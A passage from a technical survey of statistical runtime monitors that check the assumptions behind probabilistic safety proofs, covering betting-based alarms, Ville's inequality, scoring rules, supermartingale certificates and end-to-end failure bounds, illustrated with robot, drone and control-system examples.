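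One example is a receiver that alternates between "fix" and "searching" and may also break down for good. The monitor looks for the chain that makes its record most probable, which is the chain with exactly the observed transitions at their observed frequencies. Such a chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting all of them, so the property holds there with probability 0 or 1. As long as the receiver alternates, the group consists of "fix" and "searching", and the verdict is "true". When "broken" first appears, the verdict becomes inconclusive, and when it appears again at the next step, the verdict becomes "false".

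Fischer's monitor attaches a confidence to each verdict by asking how much less probable the record would be under a chain for which the verdict might be wrong. Such a chain must have an exit from the group, which the run takes with probability at least p_min whenever it is in a certain state. Every time the run has left that state by another route, the exit has become less credible by a factor of at least 1/(1 − p_min). The monitor can't tell which state might have the exit, so it uses the state that the run has left least often. If the run has left that state m times, the confidence is

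(1/(1 − p_min))^m.

With p_min at 0.1, the confidence passes 100 once m reaches 44. The confidence is a ratio of likelihoods, not a 99% probability that the verdict is right. Fischer deliberately avoids such a probability because it would require systems to be drawn at random from a distribution, whereas engineers design them.

Fischer proves that the verdict is eventually correct and that from then on the confidence grows without limit. But the monitor cannot detect when it has reached this point, because the next step may still bring a state it has never observed.

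Without p_min, the confidence would have no basis. The exit's probability could be so small that the run would almost certainly not have taken it yet, and the ratio would never rise above 1. The floor without slips had the same problem, because any record in which an event doesn't occur is compatible with that event having a small enough probability.

Fischer doesn't work out what happens if p_min is wrong, but it's easy to calculate from the formula. Suppose the engineers set p_min to 0.1, but the receiver really breaks down in 1% of its searches. It has a 64% chance of surviving 44 searches, after which the monitor reports "true" with a confidence of 103, although the evidence justifies only 1.6. The verdict is also false, because the receiver will eventually break down. The verdict doesn't depend on p_min and becomes correct after the breakdown, but by then the drone has permanently lost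 its fix. The monitor couldn't have detected the error in p_min beforehand, because the breakdown is the only transition rarer than p_min.

Fischer also used the confidence to decide how long to watch each run in a simulated test, where 58% of runs satisfied the property. Stopping each run at a confidence of 100 gave a good estimate of this share sooner than watching all runs equally long, provided the final group of states was small. With a large group the advantage disappeared, because the run has to return to every state in it many times. The method requires the monitor to see the full state. If a receiver reported "no fix" both while searching and after a breakdown, the monitor could not tell the two apart, and the verdict depends on which one it is.

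### Restating the proof

If a proof rests on an assumption that no monitor can refute, engineers may be able to prove the theorem again from one that a monitor can refute. For the drone, they would replace "eventually" with "within ten seconds". If the drone drifts at up to half a metre per second while it has no fix, the new proof requires five metres of free space in every direction, and a twenty-second deadline would require ten. A shorter deadline requires less free space but causes more alarms, many of them unnecessary. If the fix returns after eleven seconds, the drone will already have entered its fallback, even if there was nothing nearby to hit.

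Replacing an exact probability with a band of values can weaken the proof's conclusion. In the robot example, replacing the exact 0.75 with a band raised the proved chance of a fall.

Engineers can sometimes choose which conditions a safety proof relies on. The certificates that Giacobbe and colleagues monitor depend on two kinds of condition. Some require a function of the state to stay within fixed limits, and a monitor can detect a violation of these from a single reading, with no risk of a false alarm. Others limit how the function changes on average, which only a statistical test can check. If two proofs give the same bound, the one that relies more on fixed limits is easier to monitor.

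Engineers have fewer options with a number like p_min. The monitor can't check it in time, so they can only choose it cautiously. Lowering it from 10% to 1% would have covered the faulty receiver, but reaching a confidence of 100 would then have taken 459 searches instead of 44. A receiver that fails in 1% of its searches has a 99% chance of breaking down before it completes that many.

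## Testing a world model by betting against its predictions

Recent monitors test a probabilistic world model by betting against its predictions. The monitor keeps an imaginary sum of money, its *wealth*, and bets on what the environment will do next, at odds that would be fair if the model were right. If the monitor keeps winning, the model is probably wrong, so the monitor's wealth measures the evidence against the model.

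### From bets to an alarm

The wealth starts at 1. Before each step, the monitor uses the record so far to choose a payoff for every possible next state. After the step, it multiplies its wealth by the payoff of the state that occurred. The payoffs must be *fair*, which means that their expected value is at most 1 under every next-step distribution the model admits. If e(x) is the payoff for state x and U is the set of admitted distributions, the condition is

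Σ p(x)e(x) ≤ 1 for every p in U.

The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 if α is 5%.

The robust model of the robot on its line of cells allows success probabilities from 0.65 to 0.85. To test for a headwind, a monitor could multiply its wealth by 0.55/0.65, about 0.846, after a forward step and by 0.45/0.35, about 1.286, after a slip. If forward moves succeed with probability 0.65, the expected payoff is 0.55 + 0.45 = 1. A higher success probability makes the smaller payoff more likely, so the expected payoff never exceeds 1 within the model's range, which makes the bet fair. A slip followed by two forward steps takes the wealth from 1 to 1.29, then 1.09, then 0.92. In the long run, the wealth rises only if more than about 40% of the moves are slips, whereas the model allows a slip probability of at most 35%.

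A bet on a state that the model rules out can have an infinite payoff, so the monitor raises an alarm as soon as that state occurs.

### Why false alarms stay rare

As long as the environment is consistent with the robust model, no bet increases the wealth on average, whatever happened before. A process with this property is a *supermartingale*. Since the wealth starts at 1, its expected value at any later step is at most 1. The wealth is also never negative, so the probability that it is 20 or more at any single step chosen in advance is at most 1/20, or 5%.

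The monitor, however, looks at its wealth after every step, and repeated looks usually raise the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm with probability 64%. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that betting avoids this problem. The proof of *Ville's inequality* is short. Let the bettor stop betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, and keep the money from then on. Keeping the money amounts to a payoff of 1 for every outcome, which is fair, so the expected wealth after n steps is still at most 1. But if the alarm time τ is n or earlier, the bettor holds at least 1/α. Therefore

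(1/α) · P(τ ≤ n) ≤ expected wealth after n steps ≤ 1,

and so P(τ ≤ n) ≤ α. The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is also at most α.

The proof uses only the fairness of each bet, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the monitor learns from the record, changes its strategy or bets badly. The environment also does not have to be a Markov chain or keep its probabilities constant. But fairness alone does not guarantee that the monitor will detect anything. As Kurečka and colleagues note, a monitor that sets every payoff to 1 is valid but never accumulates any evidence.

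### How soon the alarm comes

Wealth is a product of payoffs, so its logarithm is a sum. The *growth rate* g of a bet is the expected logarithm of its payoff in the real environment. If the monitor repeats the bet and the environment's probabilities stay the same, the logarithm of its wealth after t steps is roughly gt. It reaches the threshold after about

log(1/α) / g

steps, provided g is positive. In the headwind, where forward moves succeed with probability 0.55, the bet above has the growth rate

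0.55 · log(0.55/0.65) + 0.45 · log(0.45/0.35) ≈ 0.0212,

with natural logarithms. Since log 20 is about 3.00, the alarm comes after about 141 steps. This is an average with a wide spread: the standard deviation is close to 120 steps. A single trip from cell 6 to the goal or the drop takes only about 32 steps on average in this wind, so the monitor would have to carry its wealth over from one trip to the next, and the alarm may well come too late for the trip in progress.

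No other fair bet does better. Let q be the true distribution and p* the closest admitted one, here a success probability of 0.65. For any fair payoffs e, the products r(x) = p*(x)e(x) add up to at most 1. The growth rate is then

Σ q log(r/p*) = Σ q log(q/p*) − Σ q log(q/r).

The last sum is never negative, so the growth rate is at most Σ q log(q/p*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth from p*. The bet above, q/p*, attains this limit. How soon an alarm can come therefore depends on how far the truth lies outside the set. If forward moves succeeded with probability 0.64, just below the band, even the best bet would need about 13,700 steps to raise an alarm.

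The logarithm matters because a high expected payoff isn't enough. With the wind behind the robot, forward moves succeed with probability 0.95. Kurečka and colleagues consider a bet that pays 1/0.85 on a forward step and nothing on a slip. Its expected payoff is 1.12, but the first slip permanently reduces the wealth to zero. A more cautious bet pays 1.1 on a forward step and 0.4 on a slip, and raises the alarm after about 67 steps. The best bet pays 0.95/0.85 and 0.05/0.15, and raises the alarm after about 59.

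The monitor can detect the harmless wind in less than half the time it needs to detect the dangerous wind, because wealth measures only how badly the model predicts.

### When betting is as good as any other test

A monitor can use any alarm rule with a false-alarm probability of at most α, and for some models other rules work better than betting. Suppose that, under the model, the robot slips on each move with a fixed but unknown probability. A fair bet would then need an expected payoff of at most 1 for every possible value of that probability, including values near 0 and near 1. Neither outcome could pay more than 1, so the wealth could never rise. But the monitor could still test the model by raising an alarm if the first ten moves alternate strictly between success and slip. If the model is correct, this happens at most 0.2% of the time, whatever the slip probability is.

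Kurečka and colleagues prove that nothing like this can happen for the robust models they study. In these models, the distributions allowed after each history form a polytope, a set with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as the set you get by giving every probability a lower and an upper limit. For any valid monitor of such a model, some betting monitor with the same α raises its alarm at least as early on every run the model allows. This is because the probabilities in these models can change at any step, so a pattern that would be suspicious only if the probability had to stay fixed is not evidence against them.

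The theorem shows that good bets exist, but a monitor still has to find them. The best bet for the headwind used the true probability of 0.55, which a real monitor doesn't know.

### Learning the probabilities of every transition

One solution is to estimate the true probabilities during the run and bet as if the estimates were correct. *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains* (Fields, Javidi and Shekhar, 2025) does this for a model that is a single known Markov chain. The payoff for each transition is its estimated probability divided by its probability in the model. The bet is fair however poor the estimates are, because its expected payoff under the model is the sum of the estimated probabilities, which is 1. If the estimates improve quickly enough, the expected alarm time is on the order of log(1/(αD))/D, where D is the divergence between the true chain and the model,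 averaged over the states according to how often the true chain visits them.

Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, extend the approach to a set of Markov chains. Their test counts the observed transitions and finds the chain in the set that fits the counts best. It raises an alarm if even this chain fits much worse than the observed frequencies do. They prove that no valid test can have an expected alarm time much below log(1/α)/D, and that their test approaches this limit as α goes to zero. Here D is now the divergence from the closest chain in the set.

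At ordinary values of α, most of the time before an alarm goes into learning from the data. Observed frequencies always fit their own data better than any fixed chain does, so the threshold has to include an allowance for this. For a chain with 64 states, the allowance starts at 64 × 63 = 4,032, while the usual log(1/α) term adds only 3 when α is 5%. In simulations at that level, the average alarm time rose from 666 steps with 32 states to 2,517 with 64 and 9,701 with 128. Lowering α from 10% to 1% doubles log(1/α), but it increased the alarm time by only about a fifth. The test was also far more conservative than necessary. In a five-state example with α at 5%, Sethi and colleagues estimated the real false-alarm probability at around 10⁻³⁰.

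Both results on alarm times assume that the true chain keeps returning to all its states. A robot that stops at the goal or falls off the line doesn't meet this condition. Even when a system meets it, the tests estimate probabilities for each state separately. On a windy line with 13 cells and two directions of movement, they have to estimate 26 success probabilities, although the same wind affects them all.

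### Scoring the predictions instead

*Alignment Monitoring*, by Henzinger and colleagues, pools the evidence from all states into one number. It compares each prediction with what happened using a *scoring rule*, a formula from weather forecasting and similar fields. The Brier score, for example, counts the state that occurred as 1 and the others as 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the predicted probabilities. Lower scores are better. If the robot's model predicts success with probability 0.75, a forward step scores 0.125 and a slip scores 1.125. The average should be 0.375 if the model is right, but in the headwind it is 0.575.

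The monitor reports the average score so far with a margin of error. These intervals form a *confidence sequence*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true expected average up to that step. The proof again constructs a supermartingale, so the monitor can run indefinitely. It needs no assumptions about how the environment works, but the margin is rather wide. With δ at 5%, the published formula gives an interval around 0.575 that excludes 0.375 after about 280 steps. The best bet against a model with the single value 0.75 would need about 32 steps.

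A score is also hard to interpret on its own, because a bad average may only mean that the environment is unpredictable. With the wind behind the robot, the average falls to 0.175, so the wrong model scores better than it would if it were right. Henzinger and colleagues therefore offer a second monitor that compares the model with a reference model on the same observations. A model that predicts each of the robot's moves with probability 0.5 always scores 0.5, so the verified model scores worse than that model in the headwind.

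The experiments used eight Markov chains, with five runs of 1,000 steps for each comparison. One type of corruption replaced a model's probabilities with their reciprocals and rescaled them. The monitor then needed 29 to 52 observations on average to detect that the true chain predicted better. When the corruption was moderate random noise instead, the monitor needed 71 to 105 observations on five chains and reached no decision on the other three.

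The method can also give more weight to the predictions that matter for a particular proof. In one example, a bank wants to compare how often two groups of applicants receive loans. The model is wrong about how many people from each group apply and how many of them repay, but right about the bank's decisions. With all the weight on the decisions, the monitor correctly found no discrepancy, while the unweighted monitor found one. In another example, safety depends on a group of states that the system supposedly never leaves. Giving transitions out of the group a weight of 1 and all others 0.05 meant that the monitor detected the model's error earlier. Weighting partly addresses the problem of harmless errors, although Henzinger and colleagues say they have no systematic way to derive the weights from a safety specification. An alternative is to monitor the certificate a proof rests on instead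 of the model.

### Turning any hunch into a fair bet

Kurečka and colleagues treat the transition-wise and scoring-rule monitors as two extremes. Transition-wise bets can express any error but require a lot of learning, while scoring-rule bets require little learning but can express few errors. Their design lies in between. It assigns a positive weight to each possible next state, by any method, and then converts the weights into a fair bet, for which they study two conversions.

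The *scale construction* treats the weights as relative stakes and divides them by the largest expected weight under any admitted distribution. Suppose the robot's monitor puts a weight of 1 on a forward step and 1.2 on a slip. The largest expected weight is 0.65 + 0.35 × 1.2 = 1.07, so the payoffs are about 0.93 for a forward step and 1.12 for a slip.

The *reverse information projection* treats the weights as a guess about the true probabilities. It finds the admitted distribution closest to the guess in Kullback–Leibler divergence, then divides the guess by that distribution to get the payoffs. A guess of 0.55 gives the best headwind bet. A guess of 0.70 is inside the band, so the closest admitted distribution is the guess itself and both payoffs are 1. The monitor then doesn't bet, which is right if the environment is in the band at that moment. The stakes of 1 and 1.2 would lose about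 1.3% of the wealth per step if the true probability were 0.70.

With the right weights, either conversion can produce a bet at least as good as any given fair bet. The choice of conversion matters when the monitor can choose only from a limited family of weights, because the projection turns many different guesses into the decision not to bet. If the model gives an interval for each probability, both conversions are fast enough to run at every step.

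### A mixture of bettors

Kurečka and colleagues choose the weights by describing each possible next state with a few numbers, called *features*. One version uses the coordinates of the next cell and the logarithm of its predicted probability. The monitor multiplies each feature by a parameter, adds the results and takes the exponential of the sum. A single parameter for the coordinate can then represent a guess that the robot drifts to the right, wherever it is on the line.

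The right parameters are unknown, so the monitor divides its initial wealth among many bettors with different parameters and adds up their wealth. The total is still the wealth of a fair bettor. Suppose two bettors start with half each, one making the best bet for a headwind and the other the best bet for a tailwind. In a headwind, the first must multiply its half by 40 to reach 20 alone, which takes about 174 steps instead of 141. Not knowing the wind's direction adds at most about 33 steps. The *mixture of linear monitors* uses 300 bettors with parameters drawn at random from a normal distribution.

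A theorem limits the cost of this ignorance for a mixture over the whole normal distribution, which the 300 bettors approximate. Let θ be any fixed choice of the d parameters, B the largest absolute value of a feature and s the standard deviation of the normal distribution. After T steps, the logarithm of the mixture's wealth falls short of that of the bettor with parameters θ by at most

‖θ‖²/(2s²) + d log(1 + 2BTs) + d/2.

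This *regret bound* holds on every run, not just on average. It grows only with the logarithm of T, while a good bettor's log-wealth grows in proportion to T, so for very small α the mixture raises its alarm almost as early as the best fixed choice. The bound is weak for ordinary α. With two parameters, 1,000 steps and the other quantities equal to 1, it is about 16.7, more than five times the log-wealth of 3.0 that triggers an alarm at the 5% level. The bound also compares the mixture only with bettors that use the same features, and the mixture can't make money if none of them can.

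For a practical comparison, Kurečka and colleagues used the windy line with walls at both ends. Their robot moved against the wind 90% of the time and with it the other 10%. At this ratio, the best bets have an average growth rate of 0.9 × 0.0212 + 0.1 × 0.0507 ≈ 0.024, so the alarm should come after about 124 steps. The simulated average was 130.

| Bets depend on | Best fixed parameters | Parameters learned during the run |
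|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, known in advance | 130 steps | – |
| Predicted probability and coordinates | 175 steps | 350 steps |
| Brier score of the prediction | 650 steps | 1,200 steps |
| Cell, action and next cell | – | 2,100 steps |

Part of the scoring rule's delay comes from its particular formula. The best possible bets that use only the predicted probabilities would need about 380 steps.

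### Results on 23 environments

The main experiment covered 23 environments. Eighteen were Markov chains from a standard collection, such as communication protocols and fault-tolerant circuits, with up to 18.8 million states. The other five were grids or lines with wind. For the Markov chains, the group distorted the model in nine ways, and for the grids it left out the wind. It tested exact models and robust ones with margins of 5% or 10%, which made 925 cases. Each case had 300 runs of up to 10,000 steps.

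In all 148 cases where the environment was consistent with the model, the share of false alarms stayed below the permitted 5%. The group compared detection on the 210,221 runs in which a reference monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. The mixture missed 5.0% of these, the scoring-rule monitor 15.8% and the transition-wise monitor 21.5%. The mixture raised the alarm earlier than the scoring-rule monitor in 35.3% of the runs and later in 11.6%. It was earlier than the transition-wise monitor in 20.4% and later in 12.0%. Most of the remaining runs were ties.

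These percentages exclude the hardest runs. By the group's counts, the environment was outside the model in about 233,000 runs. In roughly one in ten of those, even the reference monitor raised no alarm within 10,000 steps, because the error was too small or the run visited the affected states too rarely.

For the scoring-rule monitor, the projection gave an earlier alarm than the scale construction in 77.2% of the runs and a later one in 5.0%, although the scale construction detected more errors overall. The choice between these two conversions hardly affected the mixture's results, but the choice of features affected them much more. On the windy grids, the mixture with coordinates detected nearly twice as many errors as the mixture without them, 3 times as many as the scoring-rule monitor and 5.6 times as many as an adaptation of the transition-wise monitor by Fields and colleagues. The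 test by Sethi and colleagues detected none of the errors on the grids.

### Errors that cancel

The scoring-rule monitors did especially badly on the windy grids and lines of the main experiment, where the robot picked its direction at random. The Brier-score version missed 93% of the runs in which the reference monitor raised an alarm.

For example, if the robot on the line tries each direction half the time, half its moves succeed with probability 0.55 and half with probability 0.95. On average 75% succeed, as the model predicts. The Brier score is 0.125 after any success and 1.125 after any failure, whichever direction the robot tried. The sequence of scores therefore has the same probabilities as if the model were right, and no rule based on the scores alone can raise an alarm with probability above α, however long it runs.

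The error makes a robot that picks directions at random look much safer than it is. In the model, this robot is equally likely to reach the goal and the drop from cell 6. But with the wind blowing towards the drop, it moves that way 70% of the time and falls in more than 99 of 100 runs. A monitor that also records the direction of each move can easily detect the error. The best bets would grow by about 0.036 per step and raise an alarm after about 83 steps, sooner than when the robot always walks into the wind.

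Coordinates solve this problem, but the experiment's designers knew that the missing factor was a wind with a fixed direction. Suppose instead that the robot always moves forward and the wind changes direction at every step, so that the probability of success alternates between 0.55 and 0.95. Even with coordinates, the monitor would again observe the predicted average of 0.75 and make no money in the long run. To detect this wind, it would have to distinguish odd steps from even ones, and its designer would have to think of that beforehand.

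## Monitoring the safety certificate rather than the whole model

A monitor that bets against a world model reacts to any error in it, even one that makes the system safer, such as the wind behind the robot on its line of cells. But a safety proof rarely uses everything in the model. Many proofs depend on a single inequality, and a monitor can test only that.

### How an expected decrease bounds the chance of harm

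The inequality concerns a *certificate*, a function that assigns a number to every state. A suitable certificate for the robot is V(x) = r^x, where x is the cell and r = 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.538 is the odds of a slip in the worst case of the robust model. V is 1 at the drop and shrinks with every cell towards the goal. If a forward move succeeds with probability p, the expected value of V after the next step is

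V(x) · (p·r + (1 − p)/r).

The factor in brackets is 1 when p is 0.65 and smaller when p is higher, so V never rises on average while the environment stays in the band.

Such a function is a *supermartingale certificate*, also called a barrier certificate when it is used for safety. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for a barrier certificate: V is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any safe state its expected next value is at most its current value. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V(x₀), the value at the start. The argument is the same as for Ville's inequality, with V in place of the wealth. If we freeze each run when it first becomes unsafe, V is at least 1 in every unsafe run, yet its expected value is still at most V(x₀). Starting from cell 6,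 the bound is r^6, or 2.4%, as before.

The proof uses the model only to establish the third condition, which requires p to be at least 0.65 but doesn't depend on the model's upper limit of 0.85. With the wind behind the robot, p is 0.95, so the model is wrong, but V falls by 40% per step on average and the 2.4% bound still holds. In the headwind, V rises by 13% per step on average, and the proof no longer guarantees the bound.

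A monitor that tests only this condition can detect the headwind just as fast. V falls by 46% after a forward step and rises by 86% after a slip. Dividing these changes by the largest possible fall gives scores of −1 and 1.86. If the monitor stakes a fraction λ of its wealth, a forward step multiplies the wealth by 1 − λ and a slip multiplies it by 1 + 1.86λ. With λ = 2/13, the multipliers are 0.846 and 1.286, the same as those of the best headwind bet. When the wind is behind the robot, every positive stake loses wealth on average.

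### From certificate values to scores

Giacobbe and colleagues generalize this idea by requiring that the certificate's expected change not exceed an allowance, which can depend on the state. For the barrier certificate above, the allowance is zero. A negative allowance requires the certificate's expected value to decrease, which can prove that a system eventually reaches a target. In continuous time, the allowance limits the average rate of change, and the monitor reads the state at fixed intervals.

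The paper's example is a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and stops once it is within distance 1. Each step takes it 0.01 closer or, if it slips, 0.01 further away. In the model, it slips with probability 1/4, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. The certificate is the distance itself, with an allowance of −0.005, so the condition is that the distance falls by at least 0.005 per step on average. This proves that the robot in the model arrives with probability 1. The real ground has a slope between distances 7 and 3 that makes slips more likely. The extra slip probability rises from zero at distance 7 to a peak of a at distance 5, then falls back to zero at distance 3. If a is positive, the condition fails everywhere on the slope.

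After each step, the monitor takes the change in the certificate, subtracts the allowance and divides the result by a *loss bound*:

score = (V(new) − V(old) − allowance) / loss bound.

The loss bound must be large enough that the score can't fall below −1, and it must be available to the monitor before the next reading. Otherwise a bet could make the monitor's wealth negative. If the monitor can't calculate the exact allowance, it must use an upper limit on it, which keeps false alarms rare but can cause it to miss a violation.

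The robot example shows how much the choice of allowance and loss bound matters. A monitor based only on the facts that the distance is never negative and the allowance is never positive could use zero as the allowance and the current distance as the loss bound. Its average score would then be positive only if the robot moved away from its target on average. The robot doesn't do so for any a up to 0.25, so no bet could make money in the long run. Giacobbe and colleagues instead use the exact allowance and a loss bound of 0.02, which gives a score of 3/4 after a slip and −1/4 after a forward step. The expected score then equals the extra slip probability. But the bound assumes that no forward step is longer than 0.025, so the monitor still relies on some knowledge of the system.

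### Stakes and guarantees

While the certificate's condition holds, the expected score is never positive, so no stake between 0 and 1 can increase the wealth on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of a false alarm, meaning an alarm before the first step at which the condition fails, to at most α. If a certificate has several such conditions, each needs its own monitor, with α divided among the monitors.

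The monitor can choose the stake that would have earned the most on past scores. The *uniform* version weights all stored scores equally, the *temporal* version gives more weight to recent scores, and the *spatial* version gives more weight to scores from states close to the current one. Nobody knows in advance what counts as recent or close, so the last two versions are mixtures of five bettors with different scales. The monitor also holds back some capital for bets that start later.

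A second theorem concerns detection. Suppose that for N steps in a row the expected score is at least μ and no score exceeds 1. Suppose also that one bettor starts this period with capital ρ and always stakes μ/2. The monitor then raises an alarm by the end of the period with probability at least 1 − β, provided that

N ≥ (8/μ²) · log(1/(αρβ)).

Under the strongest disturbance that Giacobbe and colleagues tested, a is 0.25, so the expected score is at least 0.125 between distances 6 and 4. With α and β at 5% and the bettor's capital at 1, N must be at least 512 × 5.99, or about 3,070 steps. The robot crosses this stretch in roughly 2,700 steps on average, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a 95% chance of an alarm there. The theorem's bound is very conservative, however, because it holds for every distribution of scores that meets the theorem's conditions. If the expected score stayed at 0.125,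 the same bettor would raise the alarm after about 410 steps on average, and the best bettor after about 79.

### How well the monitors detect violations

Giacobbe and colleagues tested their monitors on three control systems for which they could calculate exactly where the condition failed: the heating of a building, a pair of water tanks, and a moving mass that a standard feedback controller keeps near a rest point. They ran each setting 50 times, with up to 32,768 observations per run and α set to 5%. The table shows how many runs led to an alarm and, if at least half did, gives the median delay in brackets.

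| Disturbance | Observations violating the condition | Uniform | Temporal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, inflow bursts in 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, inflow bursts in 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Mass, 5% feedback loss | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Mass, 20% feedback loss | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

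In the building with 12% heating loss, the condition failed at some temperatures but held comfortably at others, and the average score over a typical run was slightly negative. A monitor that predicts the next score from this average would therefore not bet. The spatial monitor bets only at temperatures where earlier scores were high. Errors cancel here too, and tracking where each score came from again solves the problem.

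Location hardly matters for the mass because the condition fails everywhere. With 5% feedback loss, the average expected score was 0.0096, a quarter of its value with 20% loss. Under the detection theorem, a score one quarter as large requires sixteen times as many steps, which helps explain why every monitor missed more than half the runs.

Across all 18 disturbed settings of these systems, the spatial monitor raised an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for the uniform monitor and 28% for the temporal monitor. The temporal monitor did better in artificial tests where the violation began late, with a median delay of 668 observations against the uniform monitor's 3,204.

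The group also tested 16 pairs of neural-network controllers and certificates that earlier researchers had trained, each with three strengths of disturbance. When the monitors checked only that the certificate did not rise on average, the spatial monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the other two in about 11%. When they required a small decrease at every step, the figures for the same recorded runs rose to 78% and 72%. Nobody knows in how many runs the condition really failed, so these figures are not detection rates. The group had slowed down the systems' dynamics and weakened some controllers to get longer runs, and it did not verify the certificates again afterwards. The condition may therefore have failed even in undisturbed runs, so alarms in those runs don't count as false alarms.

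### Systems without chance

If a system is deterministic, the certificate must meet its condition at every step, not just on average, so a single transition can reveal a violation. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) describes such a monitor for neural barrier functions and neural Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at its goal. The systems run in continuous time, so the monitor estimates the certificate's rate of change from two successive readings. The error of this estimate shrinks as the time between readings gets shorter.

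In experiments by Yu and colleagues, systems often stayed safe even when their learned certificates did not meet the required conditions. A simulated delivery drone had to avoid 1,024 others. The barrier function met the condition on its rate of change only 45% of the time, but the drone kept clear of the others 94% of the time. A simulated ship was almost always safe despite a poor certificate. Yu and colleagues then retrained the drone's controller and certificate on the states that the monitor had flagged. After retraining, the condition held 91% of the time and the drone was safe 99% of the time. Retraining only on states that were already unsafe kept the drone safe 97% of the time. The method gives no guarantee for the retrained controller.

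Like the environment checks in *ModelPlex*, this monitor finds a violation only after it has happened. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) instead checks the certificate in advance for the states that the system could reach within a set time. One test used a satellite approaching another, with a neural certificate that a full verification had already shown to be wrong. The monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A certificate that is wrong for some states can therefore still hold for all the states that a particular run reaches. But the monitor needs a model of the system to predict the reachable states, and if that model is wrong, the monitor may check the wrong states.

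### Alarms without danger and danger without alarms

A failed certificate means that one proof no longer applies. The system may still be safe, and another certificate might prove it. On the gentlest slope that Giacobbe and colleagues tested, their robot makes 25% less progress at the steepest point but still approaches its target on average. Similarly, if the robot on the line of cells moves successfully with probability 0.64 instead of 0.65, its certificate fails at every step, but its chance of falling rises only from 2.4% to 3.1%.

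A small failure also weakens the bound only gradually. If the expected value of a barrier certificate rises by at most c per step, the chance of harm within T steps is at most V(x₀) + cT. So a rise of 0.0001 per step adds at most one percentage point over 100 steps. But an alarm doesn't give a limit on c, because it shows only that the condition has probably failed.

Cao and colleagues also bet on changes in the certificate, but their monitor stops betting when recent changes have been mostly downward. Their experiments include both harmless and dangerous violations. In one simulation, they disturbed an oscillating system from step 100 onwards, which invalidated its certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, but the system never left its safe set. In another, the certificate and the controller were learned from data, and the system left its safe set in 43% of runs.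 Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

They also tested a simulated robot arm controlled by a large neural network that follows spoken-style instructions such as "open the middle drawer". They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. When nothing stopped the arm, it left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Locking it when the monitor raised an alarm reduced this to 19. In some of those 19 runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before there was enough evidence to raise an alarm. At least 54 of the 137 alarms came in runs where the arm would have stayed inside without being locked, although it seldom completed its task in the faulty runs. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without faults. These results depend on an alarm threshold that is lower early in the run, which raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about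 27%. With the usual threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19.

The certificate may be invalid even if the monitor raises no alarm. The violation may be too small or too brief to detect, an imprecise allowance may hide it, or the condition may fail only in states that the system hasn't visited. A valid certificate doesn't rule out harm either. If the robot's moves succeed with probability 0.65, its certificate holds at every step, but 2.4% of runs still end in a fall. Cao and colleagues point out that their monitor isn't meant to predict these falls, because the falls don't contradict the certificate.

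One betting strategy does link the alarm to danger. If the monitor multiplies its wealth at each step by the ratio of the new certificate value to the old one, its wealth is always V(now)/V(start). For a robot starting at cell 6, this ratio is about 12 at cell 2 and 22 at cell 1, so a threshold of 20 triggers the alarm when the robot reaches cell 1. The robot must pass through cell 1 before it falls, so an alarm precedes every fall, whatever the wind. But the monitor is then just a proximity alarm. It provides little evidence about whether the certificate is valid, and it leaves the fallback only one step to act.

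## Adding up the chances of failure from start to finish

Harm can still occur in a system with a safety proof, an assumption monitor and a fallback. It can occur while the environment matches the model, because the proof allows harm with probability ε. It can also occur after the environment stops matching the model but before the fallback takes control, or because the fallback itself fails. An *end-to-end guarantee* adds up the probabilities of these three cases to bound the chance of harm in the real environment.

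### The bound

Let the *switching time* s be the number of steps from the alarm to the first step that the fallback controls. It is at least 1, because the monitor has to see how a step turned out before it can raise an alarm. The main controller is thus in charge of every step before τ + s. With ν for the violation time and σ for the harm time, the bound is

P*(σ < ∞) ≤ ε + P*(ν ≤ σ < τ + s) + φ.

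The middle quantity is the *exposure term*, the chance that harm occurs at or after the violation while the main controller is still in charge.

The bound comes from sorting the harmful runs by which controller was in charge. If σ is τ + s or later, the fallback was in charge, and φ bounds the chance of such a run. Otherwise the main controller was in charge, and harm came either before the violation or at or after it. The exposure term covers the second case. The argument does not require the failures to be independent, so the bound still holds if a single storm changes the floor, blinds the monitor and weakens the brakes.

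It remains to show that harm before both the violation and the switch has probability at most ε. The proof doesn't say so directly, because it covers only environments that stay inside the model for ever, and the real one leaves it. But we can construct a substitute environment Q that does stay inside. Q copies the real environment until the violation or the switch, whichever comes first, and from then on uses any distributions the model admits. Whether the next step violates the model depends only on the history so far, so Q can depart from reality just before the first bad step. The proof therefore applies to Q. A run that comes to harm before the violation and the switch is equally probable in Q and in reality, because the two agree on every step of it. Hence

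P*(σ < ν and σ < τ + s) ≤ Q(σ < ∞) ≤ ε.

Suppose the headwind on the robot's line of cells starts at step 21. Q then matches the real floor for the first twenty steps, and after that every move succeeds with probability 0.65. The 2.4% bound holds for Q, so it also holds for the real robot's first twenty steps.

### Two icy bridges

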